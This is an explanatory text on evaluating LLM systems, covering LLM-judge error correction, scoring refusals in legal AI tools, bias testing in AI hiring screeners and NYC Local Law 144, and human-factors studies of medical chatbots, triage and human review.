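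To check a judge, experts grade a random sample of the system's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The tester then calculates the share of right answers that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and the share of wrong answers that it fails (its specificity). Overall agreement is a poor substitute for these two measures because it can be high even for a judge that passes every answer, just as accuracy was high for a program that rejected every abstract.

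Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and fails 80% of wrong ones, so it wrongly passes 20%. It reports that 85% of the answers are correct. If the true share is *θ*, then

0.95*θ* + 0.20(1 − *θ*) = 0.85.

Solving for *θ* gives (0.85 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or about 87%. Among 200 answers, about 173 are therefore right and 27 are wrong. The judge passes about 165 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, for a total of 170, or 85%.

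*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a judge can overstate or understate accuracy. This judge overstates it when true accuracy is below 80% and understates it when true accuracy is above 80%. It would score a system that gets 60% of answers right at 65%, and one that gets 95% right at about 91%. It also shrinks the difference between any two systems by a quarter, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

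The correction widens the margin of error, because the judge's two rates are themselves estimates. With *m*₁ right answers and *m*₀ wrong ones in the experts' sample, and with *q*₁ for the judge's sensitivity, *q*₀ for its specificity and *p* for the share it passes, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

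The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this. If the judge grades 200 answers and the experts grade a separate random sample of 200, with 173 right and 27 wrong, the margin is about 8 points. If the experts' 200 grades were used as the score instead, the margin would be just under 5 points. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, its margin would fall only to about 5 points.

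If the developer needs only a single score, this judge adds almost nothing to the experts' grades. It is useful for grading new versions or new questions without calling the experts back each time, but only while its two rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that these rates can differ from one model's answers to another's, so a developer who changes the model should have experts grade a fresh sample.

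### Refusals and stated confidence

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but largely because it answered so few questions. When it did answer, it hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI, according to the first version of the Stanford study. A score based on all questions treats a refusal as an error, while a score based only on answered questions rises when a system avoids the hard ones. It is safer to report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, as the Stanford study roughly did.

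A deployer that needs a single number can give one point for an accurate answer, none for an incomplete one and a penalty for a hallucinated one. The table shows the Stanford results scored this way, in points per 100 questions.

| Product | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 48 | 31 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 9 | −24 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 3 | −14 |

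The two Thomson Reuters products swap ranks once a wrong answer loses more than about 1.4 times the points a right one gains. If a wrong answer loses *w* points for every point a right one gains, a system should answer only when its chance of being right is above *w* / (1 + *w*), which is 67% when *w* is 2.

Sometimes a refusal is the right answer. In the Stanford test, a tool that could not find any authority for a false premise got full credit, while one that only declined to answer did not. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that models tend to hallucinate when they answer with too few facts, and that people without a lawyer may make this worse by describing their case in lay terms or relying on popular misconceptions about the law. A test set for tools used by the public should therefore include questions that lack a fact needed to answer them, with a request for that fact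 as the reference answer.

Stated confidence should be scored separately from accuracy, since a hesitant right answer is still right. As with relevance ratings in screening, the tester checks whether the confidence is calibrated. The Brier score summarizes this as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For a wrong answer, the squared difference is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. The test prompt can distort this measurement. The Stanford team told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which made its answers easier to grade but removed most of the signs of doubt that a lawyer might have used to decide what to check.

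## Bias in screening job applicants

An LLM system can be accurate overall but much less accurate for some users. Employers use these systems to rank job applicants or reject them before a person has read their résumés, so worse results for some applicants can keep them from getting a job. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

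Evaluators test for bias in two main ways. Parity testing compares outcomes across groups of applicants. Perturbation testing changes only the name or another sign of identity in an application and checks whether the system's decision changes.

### Parity testing

A parity test has four steps:

1. Record each applicant's group, as the applicants themselves report it, and whether the system advanced them.
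2. Calculate each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advanced.
3. Divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The result is the impact ratio.
4. Check whether chance could explain the gap.

Suppose 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.28 / 0.40, or 0.70. US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method substantially disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the four-fifths guideline "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*, and it is not the legal test of discrimination.

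To check for chance, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate for both groups together. Then

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96. Here *p* is 0.34 and *z* is 1.79, so a system with no real difference between men and women would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, *z* is 5.66, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million tests. The smaller test does not rule out bias, because its 95% margin for the impact ratio runs from about 0.47 to 1.04, so the employer needs more data.

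The result also depends on whether the tester pools applicants across positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Pymetrics scored how applicants played online games and did not use an LLM, but the impact ratio is calculated the same way. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

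Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when a tester combines results across jobs. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. If a tester checks hundreds of positions separately, some will fail by chance. The 10.6% figure is corrected for this, and would be 17.6% without the correction.

Parity testing shows what happened to real applicants but cannot identify the cause. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants suited the jobs, so they could not tell whether qualifications explained part of the gap. About 60% of the applicants had not stated their race. They also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics got no recommendations, more than would be expected if the ten decisions had been independent. A single employer's data would not have shown this.

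### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Equal selection rates, which give an impact ratio of 1, are only one definition of fairness. Equal error rates mean that a qualified applicant's chance of advancing does not depend on their group, and neither does an unqualified applicant's. Equal calibration means that applicants with the same score or recommendation are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. If the base rate (the share of applicants who are qualified) differs between groups, a system generally cannot satisfy all three definitions.

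Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, and 30 of 100 in group B. The system advances 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants from group A, so 80% of A's qualified applicants advance, and 80% of those who advance are qualified. The table shows group B's results when the employer makes one measure equal to group A's. All the figures are invented.

| Equal measure | Advanced from group B | Share of B's qualified applicants who advance | Share of B's advanced applicants who are qualified | Impact ratio |
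|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 38, of whom 24 are qualified | 80% | 63% | 0.76 |
| Selection rates | 50, of whom 27 are qualified | 90% | 54% | 1.00 |
| Calibration of a recommendation | 25, of whom 20 are qualified | 67% | 80% | 0.50 |

With equal error rates, the system has the same recall and specificity in both groups. A group's selection rate is then

recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*),

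where *p* is now the group's base rate. This rises with *p* unless the system advances unqualified applicants as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless. Precision also rises with *p*, as it did in the screening of medical studies, so a recommendation is less reliable in the group with the lower base rate. A system that made no errors would satisfy equal error rates and equal calibration, but its selection rates would still differ.

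The four-fifths guideline uses selection rates, which an employer can calculate from its own records. To measure error rates or calibration, the employer must also know who was qualified, and it rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. The employer's measure of "qualified" may also be biased. If managers underrate one group's work, a system that predicts their ratings perfectly will pass a calibration test and reproduce their bias. Choosing a definition therefore means deciding which errors matter most and how far to trust the records. A US employer may not apply that definition by setting a separate cut-off for each group, as the table does to show the arithmetic, because federal law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex.

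### Perturbation testing

A perturbation test of a hiring system has five steps:

1. Choose résumés and job advertisements typical of the employer.
2. Make copies of each résumé that differ only in the name, or in another cue such as a pronoun or a club.
3. Run every copy through the whole system, with the employer's own prompt.
4. Count the pairs in which only one copy advanced, separately for each direction.
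5. Run identical copies too, to see how often the decision changes by itself.

The last step matters because some systems are inconsistent. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026), an investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. If a system compares candidates side by side, the tester should also swap their order. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which ties and preferences for one position were comparable in size to the demographic effects the auditors were trying to measure.

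Gao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 14 models. They asked each model to decide, with a single "yes" or "no", whether a candidate for a real US entry-level job should get a phone interview. Each of the 24,024 pairs contained one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name, with the same education and work history. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in selection rates was therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching decisions, gives

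(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. When researchers sent fictitious applications to large US employers in an earlier field experiment, the gap was 1.6 points.

A perturbation test can show that the name caused the change, because nothing else differs within a pair. It does not show exactly what the name conveyed. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names also carry information about education, income and citizenship. The test also cannot detect bias through features that stay the same in both copies. Pymetrics' games contained no names to swap, yet parity testing found large gaps.

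Deleting names from résumés is not enough to prevent racial bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took anonymous résumés and added an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mainly White one, and the models' decisions still differed by race.

Testing a copy of the résumé with no name is also useful. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored an underqualified résumé lower with either a male or a female name than with no name. Comparing only the male and female copies might not have revealed this.

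### Why the hiring experiments disagree

Experiments with LLMs have found bias both for and against the same groups. The experiments differed in the kind of model tested, the output requested and how identity was signalled, and any of these differences can change the result.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. The study used the models to rank 554 résumés by similarity to 571 job descriptions and selected the top 10%. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%.

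The White names in that test were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, roughly in line with the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The original names better indicate how real applicants would fare, but using equally rare names comes closer to isolating the effect of race. The reversal suggests that much of the original gap came from how often each name appeared in the models' training data.

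Chat models released since 2024 have mostly favoured Black and female candidates in yes-or-no tests. Gao and colleagues tested 13 such models. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and none significantly favoured White names. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. The researchers suggest that developers' later rounds of training reversed the earlier bias. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare training methods.

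The text around the résumé can affect bias as much as the model does. Karvonen and Marks first tested models with simple prompts that included a warning against discrimination, and found almost no bias. They then added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

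Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gap, but it was about as large after they deleted those statements. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. In models whose internals they could access, the researchers found the patterns of activity associated with race and gender and set them to a neutral value. This usually cut the gap to below 1 point, but an employer using a closed model cannot normally do it.

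Keita and colleagues found that five LLMs estimated higher salaries for men than for women, on average. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

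This test differed from Gao's in its résumés as well as its output. The male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". When the researchers used identical wording in both versions of 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior role. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. A test that swapped only names would have missed the effect of those words, which real applicants may well use to describe themselves.

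An average can also hide differences between occupations, as it did between positions at pymetrics. In a November 2026 study of 35,280 AI-written résumés for 98 occupations, the average gender gap in screening scores was near zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026).

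An employer therefore cannot rely on a published finding that a model is fair, or that it favours a particular group. The employer has to test its own prompt, for its own jobs, with the output it uses, and repeat the test after changing any of them.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires parity tests of some hiring tools under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and must publish a summary of the results. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), calls for impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women.

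The auditor compares each group's selection rate if the tool advances or classifies applicants. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor compares scoring rates, the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Equal scoring rates can hide unequal interview rates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues, who collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, criticize metrics that do not reflect how employers use the tools. They also found unclear pooling of results and missing demographic data. Many tools that appeared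 to meet the four-fifths guideline might fail it if applicants with missing data were counted.

The guidance lets auditors combine data from several employers, even if those employers used the tool for different kinds of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues object to this because pooling their own data hid the gaps in individual positions. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Among 100,000 applicants, this rule could exclude a group of 1,900 people, which is more than enough to calculate a reliable ratio.

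Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. A missing audit therefore does not prove a violation. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools, even though the city had brought no enforcement actions.

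In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city agency responsible for enforcement found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

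Supporters value the law as a precedent. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, written while the city was still drafting its rules, describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms. The response also notes that employers must account for how their systems treat actual job seekers. The published summaries let Gerchick and colleagues examine tools that outsiders can rarely study. But an employer that wants to find bias should go further than the law and calculate ratios for each job, at the cut-off it uses in practice.

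### Bias in systems that decide nothing

A chatbot that doesn't accept or reject applicants can still give some people worse answers or less ambitious advice. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. They also cite an experiment that found negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions but pronounced bias in advice on negotiating a salary, so a developer who tested only factual questions would have missed the problem.

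Both kinds of test work for answers as well as decisions. The invented shop chatbot described earlier was wrong on 45 of 750 questions from native speakers (6%) and 35 of 250 from other customers (14%). The *z* formula gives about 4.0, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the non-native speakers may have asked harder questions, perhaps about international deliveries.

A perturbation test can distinguish between the two explanations. People fluent in the language rewrite the 250 questions in standard wording without adding or removing any facts. If the error rate falls to about 6%, the original wording was the problem, and the shop needs a system that handles it better. If the rate stays near 14%, the shop should look at the topics, for example checking whether its documents cover international deliveries.

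Testing across languages works the same way, with translations in place of rewritten questions. Native speakers should check the translations, because a mistranslated question can make the chatbot look worse than it is. An LLM judge may also grade more strictly in one language than in another, so experts should measure its sensitivity and specificity separately for each language.

The four-fifths guideline is a poor test of whether a chatbot answers different groups' questions equally well. The shop's chatbot answers 94% of native speakers' questions correctly and 86% of other customers' questions. The ratio is 0.91, which easily passes the guideline's threshold of 0.8, even though the other customers get wrong answers 2.3 times as often (14% versus 6%).

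## Human factors when the public asks for medical advice

Even an accurate and unbiased system fails if people cannot use it well. Medical advice is a hard case because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and it is also a common one. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which one in four US adults used AI tools for health advice.

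### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study led from the University of Oxford. Participants assessed medical scenarios as though they were happening to them at home. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

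Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as identifying a relevant condition if it named at least one from this list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to websites they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

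| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

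The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users. If a third of the LLM users' answers succeeded, about 47% of the control group's would have. No LLM group differed significantly from the control group in choosing a course of action. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all groups tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 answers per group, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

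In the best-known comparison, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 34.5%. This gap probably overstates how much was lost when people used the models. An answer needed only one correct condition to count, which favoured long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action matters more to a patient, and the models alone got it right only 56.3% of the time.

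### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

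The models also made mistakes. Two conversations went wrong when the model focused too heavily on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In another, the model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain.

Two participants with the headache scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but GPT-4o advised one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the second participant wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o didn't ask the first participant how the headache began, as a doctor would have.

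Relevant conditions were most often lost after a model had named them. The models named at least one in about two-thirds of the conversations, but only about a third of the final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

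### Why other tests did not predict this

Medical exam questions give all the necessary facts in clinical language, so they test a model's knowledge but not its conversation with a user. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users' answers for that condition were right.

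Tests of symptom checkers, the older apps and websites that suggest diagnoses, have a similar weakness. In the first systematic study, in 2015, a researcher typed in all the cases, and most later studies used the same method, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*. Because researchers copy from written cases, these tests don't show how well the checkers work when a patient forgets to mention a detail such as where the pain is.

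Simulated patients did not predict the results with real people either, though they seem closer to real use. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the course of action. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another, real participants did only 2 or 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. A model playing a patient has read the whole scenario and can probably tell which details matter, which real users found difficult.

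### Objections and newer models

The study ran from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are old. According to The Star, OpenAI responded that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

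Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, objected that people may ask about made-up scenarios differently from how they ask about their own health. It is unclear which way this affects the results, since real patients can feel where the pain is but may also be frightened or confused. But the control group acted out the same scenarios, so the acting alone does not explain why LLM users did worse at naming conditions.

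More recent models still often give advice before asking questions. In July 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues) tested three models on four cases that opened with vague messages, such as one from a patient who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply included home-care advice. With an added instruction to ask questions first, no first reply did. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. Four cases are too few to estimate how common such failures are, but they show that a deployer can reduce premature advice through the system prompt.

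### The dispute over triage tests

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than they need. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, each in 16 versions, and required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters:

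- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: make an appointment for the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention in the next day or two
- D: leave for an emergency department immediately

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). The responses came from only four cases, each involving either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers found no under-triage in 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies.

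Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues in Australia replied in March 2026 that forcing models to choose a letter had caused much of the failure (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*). They gave five models an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. In free text, both recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

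The March version of the paper concluded that natural interaction "rescues" triage, but the team withdrew this as a general claim after testing six models on the original study's 60 cases.

| Format | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
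| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time free text did worse, partly because of the grading. LLM judges converted each free-text reply into a letter. When the prompt used the patient's wording, they graded every under-triaged emergency reply as C. These replies generally advised the patient to see someone the same day, and many added conditions for going to the emergency department, such as a high blood-sugar reading. None of the four letters fits such advice well. A doctor who reviewed 23 replies, chosen to include many that were hard to grade, considered 20 safe.

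The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people with emergencies get bad advice. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they acknowledge that a model may actually give different advice in different formats. Format also does not explain all under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage rates of 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1, based on 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions.

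All these triage tests left out the user. Telling someone to go to hospital if their blood sugar is high is safe only when they read the whole reply, own a meter and act on the result.

### Trials with real patients

Several trials have tested chatbots on people with real health concerns, although those described here used models from before 2026. The largest supports Bean's view that chatbots should ask questions as doctors do. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a Google chatbot. In one version, the user led the conversation. The other four gathered more information before making a diagnosis, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average.

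A result counted as accurate if the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a clinician. Only 1,228 users reported one. The trial also did not measure what users concluded from the suggestions, which is the step where the Oxford participants lost the most accuracy.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested another Google chatbot, AMIE, with 100 patients before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. A doctor watched every chat live and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though the supervising doctors corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

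The trial had no control group. Clinic staff had already ruled out patients who needed emergency care, and the supervising doctor spoke to each patient after the chat to correct any errors. These precautions were sensible for a first trial, but they mean its safety record does not apply to people using a chatbot alone at home.

### Comparing people, the system and both together

A human-factors test ideally scores people alone, the system alone, and people using the system on the same tasks. The benefit is how much better people do with the system than without it. If people using the system do worse than the system alone, some of its ability is going unused. In the Oxford study, the benefit for choosing a course of action was close to zero, and users scored at least 12 points below the models alone.

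Experts can also fail to make full use of a system's ability. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and did worse than the AI alone either way. In another study, doctors using an LLM diagnosed patients only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone.

Testing with people doesn't have to be very expensive. The Oxford team paid its participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time would add much more. A deployer that wants to detect only large problems can start with far fewer people.

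### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. In an invented example, 200 people ask a chatbot what kind of care they need, and it gives 160 of them the right advice.

| Chatbot's advice | People who follow it | People who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (160) | 120 | 40 |
| Wrong (40) | 24 | 16 |

The over-reliance rate is 24/40, or 60%, and the under-reliance rate is 40/160, or 25%. If everyone who rejects wrong advice then makes the right choice, 136 people (68%) choose correctly, compared with 80% if everyone had followed the chatbot. Under-reliance causes more errors than over-reliance, 40 against 24, even though its rate is lower. A warning not to trust the chatbot would reduce over-reliance, but it could easily do more harm than good by increasing under-reliance. As in screening, the tester should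 also weigh the two kinds of error by the harm they cause.

To measure reliance properly, the tester asks for each person's own answer, shows them the chatbot's advice, then asks again. Without the first answer, someone who already agreed with the chatbot would look as if they had relied on it.

Evidence is mixed on whether patients more often trust chatbots too much or too little. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that people in experiments say they would follow a chatbot's advice less than a doctor's, but this research mostly records intentions rather than behaviour. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on LLM advice whatever its quality. The Oxford transcripts show both attitudes. One user explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another withheld information to test the model's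 suggestions.

Users find it harder to judge when to rely on a system whose behavior they cannot predict. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a case in which a patient reported suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses when the case did not include laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when normal results were added.

### Testing human review

Deployers often have a person check a system's outputs, sometimes because the law requires oversight and sometimes because an agent isn't reliable enough to work alone. The protection this gives depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. If 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, 1% of outputs are wrong after review.

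Testers can measure this by planting known errors among ordinary outputs and calculating the reviewer's recall and specificity. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, and they should be about as rare, because people become less watchful when they seldom find anything wrong. Testers also have to remove any planted errors the reviewer misses before they reach a patient.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer misses errors. If a reviewer catches all of 20 planted errors, the deployer can be 95% confident only that the reviewer misses fewer than about 14% of such errors. In the AMIE trial, the corrections show which problems the supervising doctors noticed, but without planted errors nobody can tell how many they overlooked.

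Workload also affects the result. Testers can record how long each case takes and ask reviewers to rate the mental effort and time pressure, for example with NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Each AMIE supervisor watched one conversation in full, which few clinics could do for every patient. If a clinic plans to have one doctor watch ten chats at once, it should test the doctor under those conditions.

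### Whether users' impressions match the results

Satisfaction surveys can't replace measurements of how well users perform. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing a course of action.

Tan and colleagues compared patients' impressions with expert ratings in a randomized study of 802 adults preparing for a doctor's appointment. Some used a chatbot that took them through the preparation step by step, and others used the same model with minimal instructions. After using the structured chatbot, 73.8% of patients felt prepared, compared with 57.0% in the other group, and clinicians rated 67.2% of its sessions as comprehensive, compared with 50.6%.

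But how well prepared patients felt was not significantly correlated with how highly clinicians rated the same conversations. Many ratings were high, which makes a correlation harder to detect, so the two may still be weakly related. Neither rating measures whether the appointment itself went better.

### How the user group changes the test

The people in a test should resemble the intended users, because different users can judge different things.

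| Users | What they can usually judge | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, such as doctors | Whether the advice is correct | Whether they do better than without the system, and whether they catch planted errors at their normal pace |
| Employees, such as clinic receptionists | Whether the advice follows the clinic's procedures | Whether they recognize cases that need an expert |
| Patients | Whether they understand the advice | Whether they give the necessary facts and then choose the right care |

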